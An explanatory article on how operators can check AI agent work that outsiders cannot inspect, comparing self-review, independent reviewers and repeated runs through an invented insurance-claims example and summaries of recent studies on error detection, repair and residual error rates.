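# Quality checks for AI agent processes that outsiders cannot inspect: self-review, repeated runs and divergence alerts

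## What is a private agent process, and how can an error pass through it unseen?

A private agent process is work by an AI agent in which the inputs, the intermediate steps or both are hidden from outside parties, who see at most the result. An outside party is anyone who relies on the result but cannot inspect how the agent produced it, such as a claimant waiting for a payment or an auditor with a one-page summary. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, can still test the work before releasing it. It can have the agent review its own result, run the same input several times, and hold a result back when the runs disagree too much. Each of these checks catches some errors and misses others, and an outsider cannot tell a wrong result that has passed them from a right one. The errors discussed here are mistakes. Deliberate concealment by an agent is a separate problem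 that requires other methods.

### Agents and runs

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems along the way. The exact definition is not settled. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, required four properties. An agent had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It had to pursue a high-level objective without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a database) on its own. It also needed write access to a computer and the ability to handle loosely specified tasks of more than one kind. The survey excluded company-internal products and agents for a single domain, so its figures leave out much of the work that is most likely to be private.

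A run is one complete execution of the agent on one input. Two runs on the same input can have different outcomes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and ran every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, to zero where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, which they attributed to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another.

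### Why a process is closed

Agent processes are often private because of the data they handle. A claims file, for example, holds medical reports and bank details that the operator has no right to share. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives a commercial example, describing systems used only in-house that have full access to detailed behavioural data about a company's users. A product sold to outside customers would rarely get such access.

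Operators keep other processes private to protect trade secrets. An agent's steps reveal how its operator has organised the work, including which tools the agent calls, in which order and with which instructions. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that details of how a developer uses its models could expose proprietary workflows to competitors. They think developers would avoid most of this risk by giving the public high-level summaries and sharing the sensitive details only with trusted third parties.

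Providers of many current models also withhold the reasoning itself, the long intermediate text a model writes before it answers. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three motives for this: the text is long and full of abandoned attempts, it would help a competitor copy the system, and a provider that hides its internals can change them without disturbing customers. For four OpenAI models, the paper reports between 25 and 46 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for every token of answer. Its concern is billing, since customers pay for the hidden tokens, but they also cannot look for the step at which an answer went wrong.

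Outsiders can see least when an AI system is used purely internally, because even the result may never leave the company. AI developers increasingly use their own models to write code, generate training data and run evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues note that this use faces limited external oversight. An earlier primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), calls its own account of such systems speculative because outsiders lack insight into them.

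### Who can see what

"Closed" can describe two situations. In the first, the operator can inspect everything and outsiders cannot. For example, an insurer that runs an agent on its own machines has the files and a log of every tool call. If the agent uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, the insurer can also have the model's raw reasoning text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process this text, which OpenAI's hosted models do not provide.

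In the second situation nobody can inspect the whole process. An operator who rents a model from a provider sees the inputs, tool calls and results, but not the reasoning that connects them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation page on how Claude models reason, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The operator can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent models return only an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the operator passes back in later requests. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, with summaries on request. Customers whose agreement forbids OpenAI to retain data can receive the reasoning in encrypted form, so there may be no readable record of it after the run ends. Staufer and colleagues found a wider version of this split in platforms on which businesses build their own agents, where the platform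 cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

A full log matters most after a check has flagged something, because the operator can use it to find the faulty step. Without one, the operator has to redo the work from the file. The checks themselves work with or without a log, because reviewing one finished result or comparing several requires the inputs and the results but not the hidden reasoning.

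Of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 10 give ordinary users detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed traces. Another 12 offer no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many of the business platforms, it is unclear from the public documents how much users can see.

Vendors also change what these displays show. In early 2026 Anthropic updated Claude Code, its programming agent, so that a line such as "Read 3 files" replaced the names of the files. *« Suppression idiote d'informations précieuses »*, a report on the French site Developpez, collects the complaints that followed. Developers had used the file names to notice at once when the agent was drawing on the wrong material, and to stop it. The names remained available through a keyboard shortcut, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny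 defended the change as a way to reduce noise. The complaints are anecdotal, but they show that a visible step lets a person catch an error while the work is still under way. In a second dispute, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions and linked a drop in quality to the moment when Claude Code began hiding its reasoning. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports Anthropic's reply that the setting hid the reasoning from the screen without reducing it, and that the company had separately lowered the default level of effort. Laurenzo's team could see that the results were worse, but it had to take Anthropic's explanation on trust.

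### A thousand insurance claims

The calculations from here on use an invented example in which an insurer runs an agent on 1,000 confidential claims. For each claim, the agent reads the policy, the damage report and the invoices, and computes a settlement amount. The recipient, such as a fund that pays out based on the insurer's figures, gets only a list of the 1,000 amounts.

The setting is realistic enough. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* reported that CLARA Analytics had launched what it calls an end-to-end AI workforce for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that Allianz Partners has used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes, though people still make the decisions there. Wrong amounts are also a plausible error. In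 one of the two task sets that Rabanser and colleagues used, a simulation of airline customer service, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The simulation had only 26 usable tasks, so it supports the choice of example but is weak evidence of how often a claims agent would err.

### The three checks

Self-review comes first. After the agent computes an amount, the same model checks it for mistakes before the agent submits it. The model may correct the amount or flag the claim for a person to review.

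For the repeated runs, the operator then gives the agent the same claim several times, each time from the beginning and without the earlier answers, and collects the amounts. Any difference between the amounts is called divergence.

In the last step, the alert, a simple program compares the divergence with a limit the operator set in advance, for instance 5% of the amount. If the divergence exceeds the limit, the program withholds the result or sends it to a person.

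A storm causes $12,000 of damage to a house and a garage. The insurance policy has a deductible (the part the customer bears) of $1,000 per storm, so the correct payout is $11,000. The agent misreads the clause as $1,000 per building and arrives at $10,000. On self-review, the same model may well misread the clause again, and it correctly finds no error in the subtraction. Four more runs also give $10,000, so divergence is zero, no alert goes off, and the recipient sees a plausible figure. An error that recurs on every or nearly every run of the same input is a stable error.

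If the agent had instead overlooked an invoice in two of five runs, the amounts would have differed and the alert could have detected the difference. An error like this, which appears in only some runs, is unstable. Whether an error is stable doesn't depend on how serious or obvious it is, so a person with the policy in hand might still spot the deductible problem in a minute. A stable error can also originate outside the model. If the scanned invoice is missing a digit, every run starts from the same wrong number.

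### Four rates

To know how well a check works, an operator needs to count both the wrong results it passes and the right results it stops. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 amounts are wrong, and a check flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. These figures are illustrative, and measured values come later.

| | Flagged | Released without a flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 60 | 40 | 100 |
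| Right amount | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong results that the check does not flag, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right results that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Coverage is the share of all results that the operator releases without a flag, 850 of 1,000, or 85%. The residual error rate is the share of released results that are wrong, 40 of 850, or 4.7%.

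The miss rate and the residual error rate count the same 40 claims against different totals, and it is easy to quote one where the other belongs. The recipient cares about the residual error rate, because it receives only released amounts. That rate depends on the check and also on how good the agent was to begin with. If *e* is the share of wrong results before the check, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

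residual error rate = *e* × *m* ÷ (*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*)).

With *e* at 10%, this gives 0.04 ÷ 0.85, the 4.7% above. If the agent got 20% of the claims wrong and the check performed equally well, 80 of the 800 released amounts would be wrong, a residual error rate of 10%. If the agent got only 1% wrong, the rate would fall to about 0.4%. A recipient can therefore learn little from an advertised miss rate of 40% unless the operator also gives the agent's error rate.

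False alarms have little effect on the residual error rate. A check with the same miss rate and no false alarms would release 940 amounts, 40 of them wrong, which is 4.3%. False alarms do create work, because 90 of the 150 flagged claims were right and somebody has to look at each of them. An operator who accepts many false alarms can also get a low residual error rate easily, by flagging almost everything and releasing only the easiest claims, so the rate is hard to interpret when it is quoted without its coverage.

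### Why a passed check proves nothing about one claim

Before the check, a claim picked at random from the thousand has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the check flags it, the chance rises to 40% (60 of 150). If the check passes it, the chance falls to 4.7% (40 of 850), so a pass makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. The storm claim with the double deductible is one of those 40, and its record is as clean as those of the 810 correct claims that passed.

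The 4.7% is also an average over a particular mix of claims, so it does not apply evenly. Suppose that all 40 missed errors come from one unusual policy form, and that the check released 50 claims on that form. A customer with that policy then faces an 80% chance of a wrong amount, while the other 800 released claims contain no errors. Stable errors tend to cluster like this because a misread clause causes an error wherever it occurs. A recipient who sees only the amounts cannot tell which group a claim belongs to.

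Stronger technical guarantees exist, but they cover whether a computation was run as claimed, and an agent can misread a deductible even when it was. Attestation is evidence that a particular program ran, and auditing frameworks such as *IMMACULATE* (2026) aim to show, without opening up the model, that a provider carried out the computation honestly.

Whether 4.7% is good enough depends on what happens to the released results and on how large the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone, because a person reviews the assistant's output before it takes effect. The 850 released amounts go out without that review. None of the four rates records the size of an error, so a settlement that is $10 short counts the same as one that is $100,000 short.

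## How many of its own errors does an agent find when it reviews its work?

In the studies below, which differ in their models, tasks and kinds of review, self-review caught between 29% and 85% of wrong results. In the largest test on working agents, it caught 61%, and the agents repaired the errors they found about half the time.

### Three forms of review

In the simplest form of self-review, the model rereads the input and its finished answer and judges whether the answer is right. This takes little compute, but in the storm claim it helps only if the model reads the deductible clause differently the second time.

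In re-solving, the operator hides the finished answer, has the model work out the claim again and compares the two amounts. The earlier answer can no longer influence the model, but the model can still repeat the same misreading. Re-solving uses the second solution only to judge one fixed answer, an idea that repeated runs, covered in later sections, extend.

An external test compares the answer with something other than the model's own judgement. For example, a coding agent can run the program it has written, and a claims agent could look up the deductible in the insurer's policy database or have a script add up the invoices. The model usually still chooses the test and interprets the result, and it can make mistakes in either step.

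All three forms of review need separate figures for detection and repair. Detection is the share of wrong answers that the review flags, or 100% minus the miss rate. Repair is the share of those flagged wrong answers that the agent then corrects. An insurer that sends every flagged claim to a person needs only the detection figure. If the agent revises its own work, the insurer needs both, and false alarms become more dangerous because the agent may replace a right amount with a wrong one.

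Early studies disagreed on whether self-review worked. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues reported gains from Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. In 2024 Huang and colleagues found that self-correction without outside feedback did not improve reasoning and often made it worse. Tyen and colleagues, also in 2024, attributed the problem to poor detection, since models struggled to find their mistakes but corrected them reliably when told where they were. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, reports a contrary case in which detection was high but repair was poor. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, report that many of the early gains came from sampling more answers rather than from deliberate correction.

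### Ten agents and their first complete solutions

An agent's log usually shows whether its checks passed, but not whether the work was correct when they ran. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a way to determine this for terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer's command line. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. Each task has an official evaluator, a program hidden from the agent that decides whether the work is correct.

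Three language models read each log and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted. They also recorded whether the agent then checked that solution and what the first round of checks showed. The researchers then started a fresh copy of the task, replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point and ran the official evaluator on the result. The replay worked in 98% of 2,549 attempts. In one example, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its first full version looked finished, but the proof checker rejected a line, and the model rewrote that part and passed. That run counts as a wrong first solution that the agent detected and repaired.

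The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases, although the software that connected them to the terminal did not instruct them to. Those checks exposed 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and just over 90% of the right solutions passed without showing an error. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, so an error result was much more trustworthy than a clean one.

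Luo and colleagues counted an error as detected if the output of the check showed it, even if the agent failed to notice, which raises the 61.4%. But they counted only the first round of checks, which lowers the figure because agents often went on working afterwards. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points between its first and final solutions. About 19 of those points came from repairing errors from the first round, and the other ten or so came from later work on solutions that had passed it. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 logs that people had reviewed by hand, the three labelling models agreed with the human verdict 77% to 87% of the time.

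### Why only half of the passed solutions were right

Of the solutions that passed the agent's own check, 51.5% were right. That looks no better than tossing a coin, but the figure says as much about the difficulty of the tasks as about the checks, because 68% of the first solutions were wrong to begin with. In 1,000 such solutions, 681 would be wrong and 319 right. The checks would pass 263 of the wrong ones and 288 of the right ones, so about 52% of the passes would be right. (The small difference from 51.5% arises because Luo and colleagues average over models.)

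On the insurer's 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, the same checks would pass 39 wrong amounts and 812 right ones. The residual error rate would be 4.5%, close to the 4.7% that the invented check left in the earlier example.

However, an operator can't assume that the detection rate stays the same as the agent improves. The table shows results for four of the ten models and the average for all ten.

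| Model | First solutions right | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions right | Detected errors repaired | Final solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

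The four models with the best final results detected 49% to 58% of their wrong solutions, while the other six each detected more than 62%. A plausible reason is that stronger models make fewer crude mistakes, such as a program that does not start, so their remaining errors are harder to expose. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a better agent makes fewer errors but misses a larger share of them when it checks its work. With GPT-5.5's rates and 10% of claims wrong at the start, the residual error rate would be 5.8% instead of 4.5%.

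### What happened after detection

Repair varied much more than detection. On average, the agents repaired 49.4% of the errors that their first checks exposed, ranging from 24% to 76%. So of 100 wrong first solutions, the agents detected about 61 and repaired about 30. The other 70 or so either passed the first check or stayed wrong after the agent saw evidence of an error.

Across the ten models, repair rates had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the importance of repair than it appears, because part of the correlation comes from counting repaired solutions towards final accuracy, and because a model that is good at solving tasks should also be good at fixing its mistakes.

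Luo and colleagues then tried to train smaller models to check their work better. The small model produced a first solution, then the stronger GLM-5.2 took over, checked the work and repaired it where needed. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution and trained the small model on GLM-5.2's part alone. This raised the success rate of three Qwen3.5 models on terminal tasks by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Training on runs that GLM-5.2 had done entirely by itself, including the first solution, raised it by 4.5 to 8.6 points less.

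Training models to imitate complete runs also lowered their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, by 6 to 26 points. The scores of models trained only on the checking and repair changed by between -2 and +4 points. Only part of the gain on terminal tasks came from better checking. On average, about 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 points from later error detection and repair combined. To copy the method, an operator would need a model it can train and a set of tasks with known answers. An insurer might use old claims that people have already audited.

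### When the model only rereads

Self-review did much worse when models answered questions about medical images such as X-rays. Terminal agents can run commands, but these models have only the image. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on five sets of medical questions with images. Its procedure, VeriMap, keeps the model's answer unchanged, shows it to the same model in a new conversation with the image and question, and asks whether it is correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

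A lenient reviewer would produce this result even if it treated all answers alike. To test for that, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without naming the source, and collected 122,364 judgements. They compared the odds of a model accepting its own wrong answers with the odds of it accepting those of other models, where the odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. After adjustment for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for a model's own wrong answers. A model that accepts half of the wrong answers from others would accept about 70% of its own at the lower ratio and about 90% at the higher one.

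This might just be a model's general preference for its own phrasing. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models also favoured their own right answers, but the preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). For three of the six models, the difference could not be distinguished from zero. A general preference for their own output therefore explains some of the effect. The rest seems to come from something specific to errors, perhaps a blind spot that affects both answering and judging.

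Hiding the proposed answer from the reviewer mostly did not help, as it should have if seeing that answer had misled the reviewer. When the models retried problems they had failed, without seeing their earlier answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the same error or one compatible with it. In a stricter count on a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the second attempts were right.

Showing the model more of the image did not reliably help either. When the researchers replaced images with similar ones from the same dataset, the models kept 66.4% of their wrong acceptances and 70.4% of their right ones, so the swap did little to distinguish the two. In a smaller test, the researchers marked or cropped the relevant part of the image. The models then accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, but did not get measurably better at telling them apart.

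### Turning an answer into a small test

Jin and colleagues developed MirageCheck to address these failures. For an answer such as "a shadow lies in the left lung," it tries to replace a general verdict with one narrow observation that could prove the answer wrong. It checks only answers that the model accepted on rereading, and it uses the same model throughout, in fresh conversations.

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. Say it now names the right lung. This second answer is the rival.
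2. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as "On which side is the shadow?"
3. In a new conversation, the model sees the image and that question but neither answer. It writes down what it observes, and the procedure fixes this record.
4. The model receives the record and the two answers in random order, without a label showing which came first, and picks the one that the record supports. If it picks the left lung, the acceptance stands. Otherwise the procedure withdraws it.

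The rival answer is used only to decide what to check, not as a vote, so even a wrong one can lead to a useful question. In the storm claim, a rival amount of $11,000 would raise the question of whether the deductible applies per storm or per building, which the model would then answer from the policy without seeing either amount. A rival amount of $10,000 would provide no disagreement to examine. This adaptation to claims is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

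The next table compares the methods' average results across the five datasets. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the balanced accuracy that Jin and colleagues report, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

| Form of review | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 72.9% | 16% |
| Re-solving with the answer hidden | 89.6% | 5% |
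| Noting observations first, then judging the answer | 58.9% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38% |

Re-solving missed more errors than plain rereading because the second solution often agreed with the first. MirageCheck missed far fewer but also withdrew many right answers. If these rates held for the insurer's claims, with 10% wrong at the start, rereading would leave a residual error rate of 8.8% at 83% coverage. MirageCheck would lower the residual error rate to 6.6%, but at 60% coverage it would require considerably more human work.

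The paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its results for rereading average 72.9%, as shown in the table, rather than 71.0%, and its abstract gives a gain of 14.6 points over the best competing method, where the table implies 19.4. The paper's method does better on either set of figures. Each step seems to matter. On a subset of one dataset, the full procedure had a miss rate of 53.0%, and leaving out any one of contrast, observation or matching raised it to about 70%.

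MirageCheck detects errors better than rereading does, but it does not repair them. Jin and colleagues had the models answer, review and revise for five rounds. When the models reviewed by rereading, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but improved accuracy very little.

### A reviewer from another model family

An operator can also give the review to a different model. In a pilot, Tanveer compared reviewers on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numeric answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Each reviewer saw the same 100 solutions, without the correct answers, and accepted or rejected each one. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and could revise the solution once.

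| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini rejected 85% of its own wrong answers and 35% of its right ones. Accuracy rose by 6 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.146). The reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, and accuracy rose by 12 points (*p* = 0.0005). Llama, which can solve almost none of these problems, accepted nearly every answer. Its review changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

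Gemini made up some of its objections. In one problem it rejected the correct answer, 17, with an argument about a special circle in a triangle, and then revised the answer to 7. Gemini wrongly rejected 18 correct answers in total, but it left 15 of them unchanged and replaced only three with wrong ones. If it had replaced all 18 with wrong answers, it would have finished with about 43 right answers, fewer than with no review.

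The ranking of the two useful reviewers reverses if the operator sends every rejected answer to a person, rather than having the agent revise it, and releases the rest. With Gemini as its own reviewer, 41 answers go out and 7 are wrong (17%). With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, 72 go out and 21 are wrong (29%). An operator with plenty of human reviewers might therefore prefer the strict self-review, even though it works poorly when the agent acts on its own criticism.

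The pilot is small, and Tanveer says it describes one configuration rather than review in general. It used one model to produce the solutions and one round of revision. Because of a provider's limits, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have objected to steps they could not see. The pilot also counted 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews as acceptances because they were unreadable, so the model's true detection rate is probably higher than 56%. The difference between the final scores of 58 and 64 is not significant (*p* = 0.238). There is much firmer evidence that gpt-oss-20b rejected far fewer right answers.

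Tanveer also notes that Gemini's tendency to reject its own correct answers is the opposite of the self-preference found in other work. The comparison with Jin and colleagues is imperfect, though, because they had every model judge every other model's errors, whereas Gemini judged only its own answers. Gemini may be a strict reviewer that would have rejected other models' answers just as often. The success of gpt-oss-20b also doesn't show that a model from a second family always catches what the first one misses, since different models can make the same errors.

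### Repair when the errors are already known

Samanta and colleagues separated the stages further by using an oracle, a source that has the right answers, to identify wrong answers. They had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their reasoning as a chain of separate steps. When the oracle flagged an answer as wrong, the model named the first step it judged faulty. The procedure then discarded that step and everything after it, and the model continued from the steps that remained.

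With the oracle, this gave a gain of 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some of that gain comes from the oracle itself, which stops the process as soon as an answer is right, so no right answer is sent back for revision. Real operators don't have an oracle. When the models had to detect errors for themselves, Samanta and colleagues still found a net gain, but they also found that existing self-correction methods can break more answers than they fix. The result supports the older finding that models can often repair an error once they know it exists. However, Luo and colleagues' weaker agents often couldn't, even when they were given an error message.

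### Does review help because it brings new evidence?

A common explanation for these results is that review works when it adds information that the original answer didn't use. The terminal agents, which could run their work, missed 38.6% of errors, while the medical models, which could only look again, missed about 71%. These figures fit the explanation, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for it.

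Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test with 40 medical images. The models had to judge statements about where a marked region lay, for example left or right of the centre. They were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra fact, 44% when given the region's coordinate on the irrelevant axis, and 57% when given its coordinate on the relevant axis. Only the relevant coordinate helped, and the improvement was modest even though that coordinate settled the question.

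Running code is the most common way for an agent to get outside evidence, and it helps. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave models 17 programming tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to compute how structures bend and deform. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 32.9% of trials when it had a single attempt and could not run its code, and in 65.9% when it could run and revise its code in a simple agent. Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, the agent did better than the single attempt in 41 and worse in 12. Some of the improvement will come from the extra time and attempts.

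Hamdi and colleagues then examined 249 runs in which an agent had finished and submitted a wrong program. The agent's tests left out important cases in 73.1% of these runs. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program. The categories overlap, and the percentages cover only failed runs, so they show how checks fail but not how often. Language models assigned the categories. Three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth settled the rest.

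Errors shared by the work and its check matter most in explaining why self-review misses mistakes. When an agent writes a test for its own work, the expected result comes from its own understanding of the task, even though a computer runs the test. If the claims agent believes that the deductible applies per building, it may write a script that subtracts $1,000 twice. The script will then return the agent's answer of $10,000 whether or not the agent has read the deductible clause correctly.

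One response is to have a different agent write the tests. Skill at programming is only loosely related to skill at testing. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs in 87.1% of single attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna were 54.1% and 74.3%. Hamdi and colleagues therefore had one agent write the program and another test it. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code. Only the tester could approve a submission.

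The best pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding in all three attempts, compared with at most 78.8% for a single agent. This is at best weak evidence that pairing helps. The pair used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were not among the six models that worked alone, so stronger models could explain the difference.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) provide evidence that depends less on the model. They translate mathematical formulas into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The computer can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. A translation with a changed sign or a contradictory condition can still have a valid proof. The reviewers of such translations are usually language models, which compare the Lean statement with the original.

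Mei and Douglas keep that comparison and add mechanical checks. A numerical check computes both sides of a formula for sample values. A vacuity check looks for statements that are vacuously true, for instance by testing whether the proof still works with an arbitrary conclusion. If it does, the conditions probably contradict each other. On their own collection of 471 statements, the combined method missed 5 of 289 wrong ones (1.7%), while GPT-5.5 alone as a judge missed 28 (9.7%). However, the combined method also wrongly flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. On two collections by other researchers, it again missed fewer wrong statements and flagged more correct ones.

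These totals do not show that the mechanical evidence caused the improvement, because a stricter reviewer always misses less. The results of the numerical check alone give better support. It flagged 76 statements in one outside collection. The collection's labels marked 35 as wrong, and expert review found real defects in the other 41. The language-model checks flagged 151 statements in the same collection, including 25 false alarms. The numerical check covers less, though. It cannot handle definitions or most infinite sums, and it can miss a formula that fails only at points it did not sample.

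In one case, only the numerical check found the error. A textbook-style statement claimed that an approximation error is always below a constant times a power of |*z*|. For the function *e*<sup>*z*</sup> and the first-order approximation, that would require |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|² for some fixed *C*, which fails as *z* approaches zero. The Lean version faithfully translated this false claim, and every language-model judge accepted it. Comparing the two texts more carefully would not have helped, because they matched. Likewise, if a scanned invoice is missing a digit, the insurer can only discover that the amount is wrong by checking another record, such as the repairer's own copy.

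## What does running the same input again reveal?

Running the same input again reveals errors that change between runs but misses those that stay the same. How many errors it catches depends on how an agent's mistakes are distributed across its inputs, which its average accuracy does not show. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. If an operator had released only the answers on which three runs agreed, the check would have missed roughly 26% to 62% of the errors, depending on the model.

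### Why runs differ

One cause of differences between runs is sampling. The model picks each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how much randomness there is. An agent can amplify a small difference. If it words its first search query differently, it gets different documents, and every later step builds on them. In Mehta's experiment, the runs of Llama 3.1 70B had taken different actions by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

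Runs can also differ for reasons outside the model. A tool may time out in one run and respond in the next, or a web search may return different pages. The data can also change between runs. If a repairer corrects an invoice after the first run, the two amounts will differ, though each may be right for the file the agent read. The provider's serving software also adds small variations, which matter when setting alert limits.

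### What counts as a fresh run

A run counts as fresh only if it cannot access anything an earlier run produced. Mehta sent a separate request with a new random seed for each run, and the agent's tools could only read from a fixed set of documents. A claims agent might not meet this condition. If its first run writes a note into the claim file, the second run can read the amount there and repeat it. The insurer would have to give each run its own copy of the file and withhold any payment until it has compared the results.

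Runs can also match because the model's output is not being randomized as intended. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro through a cloud service, more than 99% of the runs repeated the same actions, although the temperature was 0.7. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also changed top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its most likely tokens. An operator who had not noticed this would have paid for several runs that repeated the same actions.

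Lowering the temperature on purpose has a similar effect. In a small test with 20 questions, each run five times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence of actions in every run of a question at temperature zero. They were right 85% and 75% of the time, respectively, the same as at 0.7. The errors remained, but the agents' actions no longer differed between runs, so comparing those actions could not reveal the errors.

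### Each input has its own error rate

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a run on input *x* is wrong. For the storm claim with the misread deductible, *p* is close to 1. If the agent overlooks an invoice in two out of five runs on a claim, *p* is about 0.4 for that claim. The agent's overall error rate is the average of *p* over all inputs, written E[*p*].

Two fresh runs on the same input are independent, so the chance that both are wrong is *p*². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

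E[*p*²] = (E[*p*])² + Var(*p*),

where Var(*p*) is the variance, a measure of how much *p* differs from one input to another. If every input were equally error-prone, the variance would be zero and only the first term would remain. Any variation in difficulty adds joint errors. Eckhardt and Lee derived this result in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Even programs developed independently fail together more often than their average error rates suggest if some inputs are harder than others.

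Two invented agents that each get 10% of 1,000 claims wrong can illustrate the size of the effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each claim has only two possible answers, such as pay or refuse, so that wrong runs of the same claim always agree. The operator runs each claim three times and releases the answer only if all three runs match.

The first agent has an error probability of *p* = 0.1 on every claim, and its first run produces 100 errors. An error passes only if the second and third runs are also wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the check misses one error in 100.

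The second agent is wrong on 50 claims every time, wrong on another 100 half of the time, and right on the remaining 850. Its first run also produces 100 errors, 50 from each of the first two groups. All 50 stable errors pass the check. A quarter of the 50 unstable ones recur in both later runs, which adds 12.5 on average, so the check misses 62.5 of the 100 errors. It would miss 53% with five runs and 50.1% with ten. More runs cannot bring the miss rate below 50%, because half of the first run's errors recur every time.

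| | Every claim has *p* = 0.1 | 5% have *p* = 1, 10% have *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a single run | 10% | 10% |
| Two runs both wrong | 1% | 7.5% |
| Claims on which three runs disagree | 27% | 7.5% |
| First-run errors missed by three runs | 1% | 62.5% |
| Residual error rate after three runs | 0.14% | 6.8% |
| Error rate if the majority of three decides | 2.8% | 10% |

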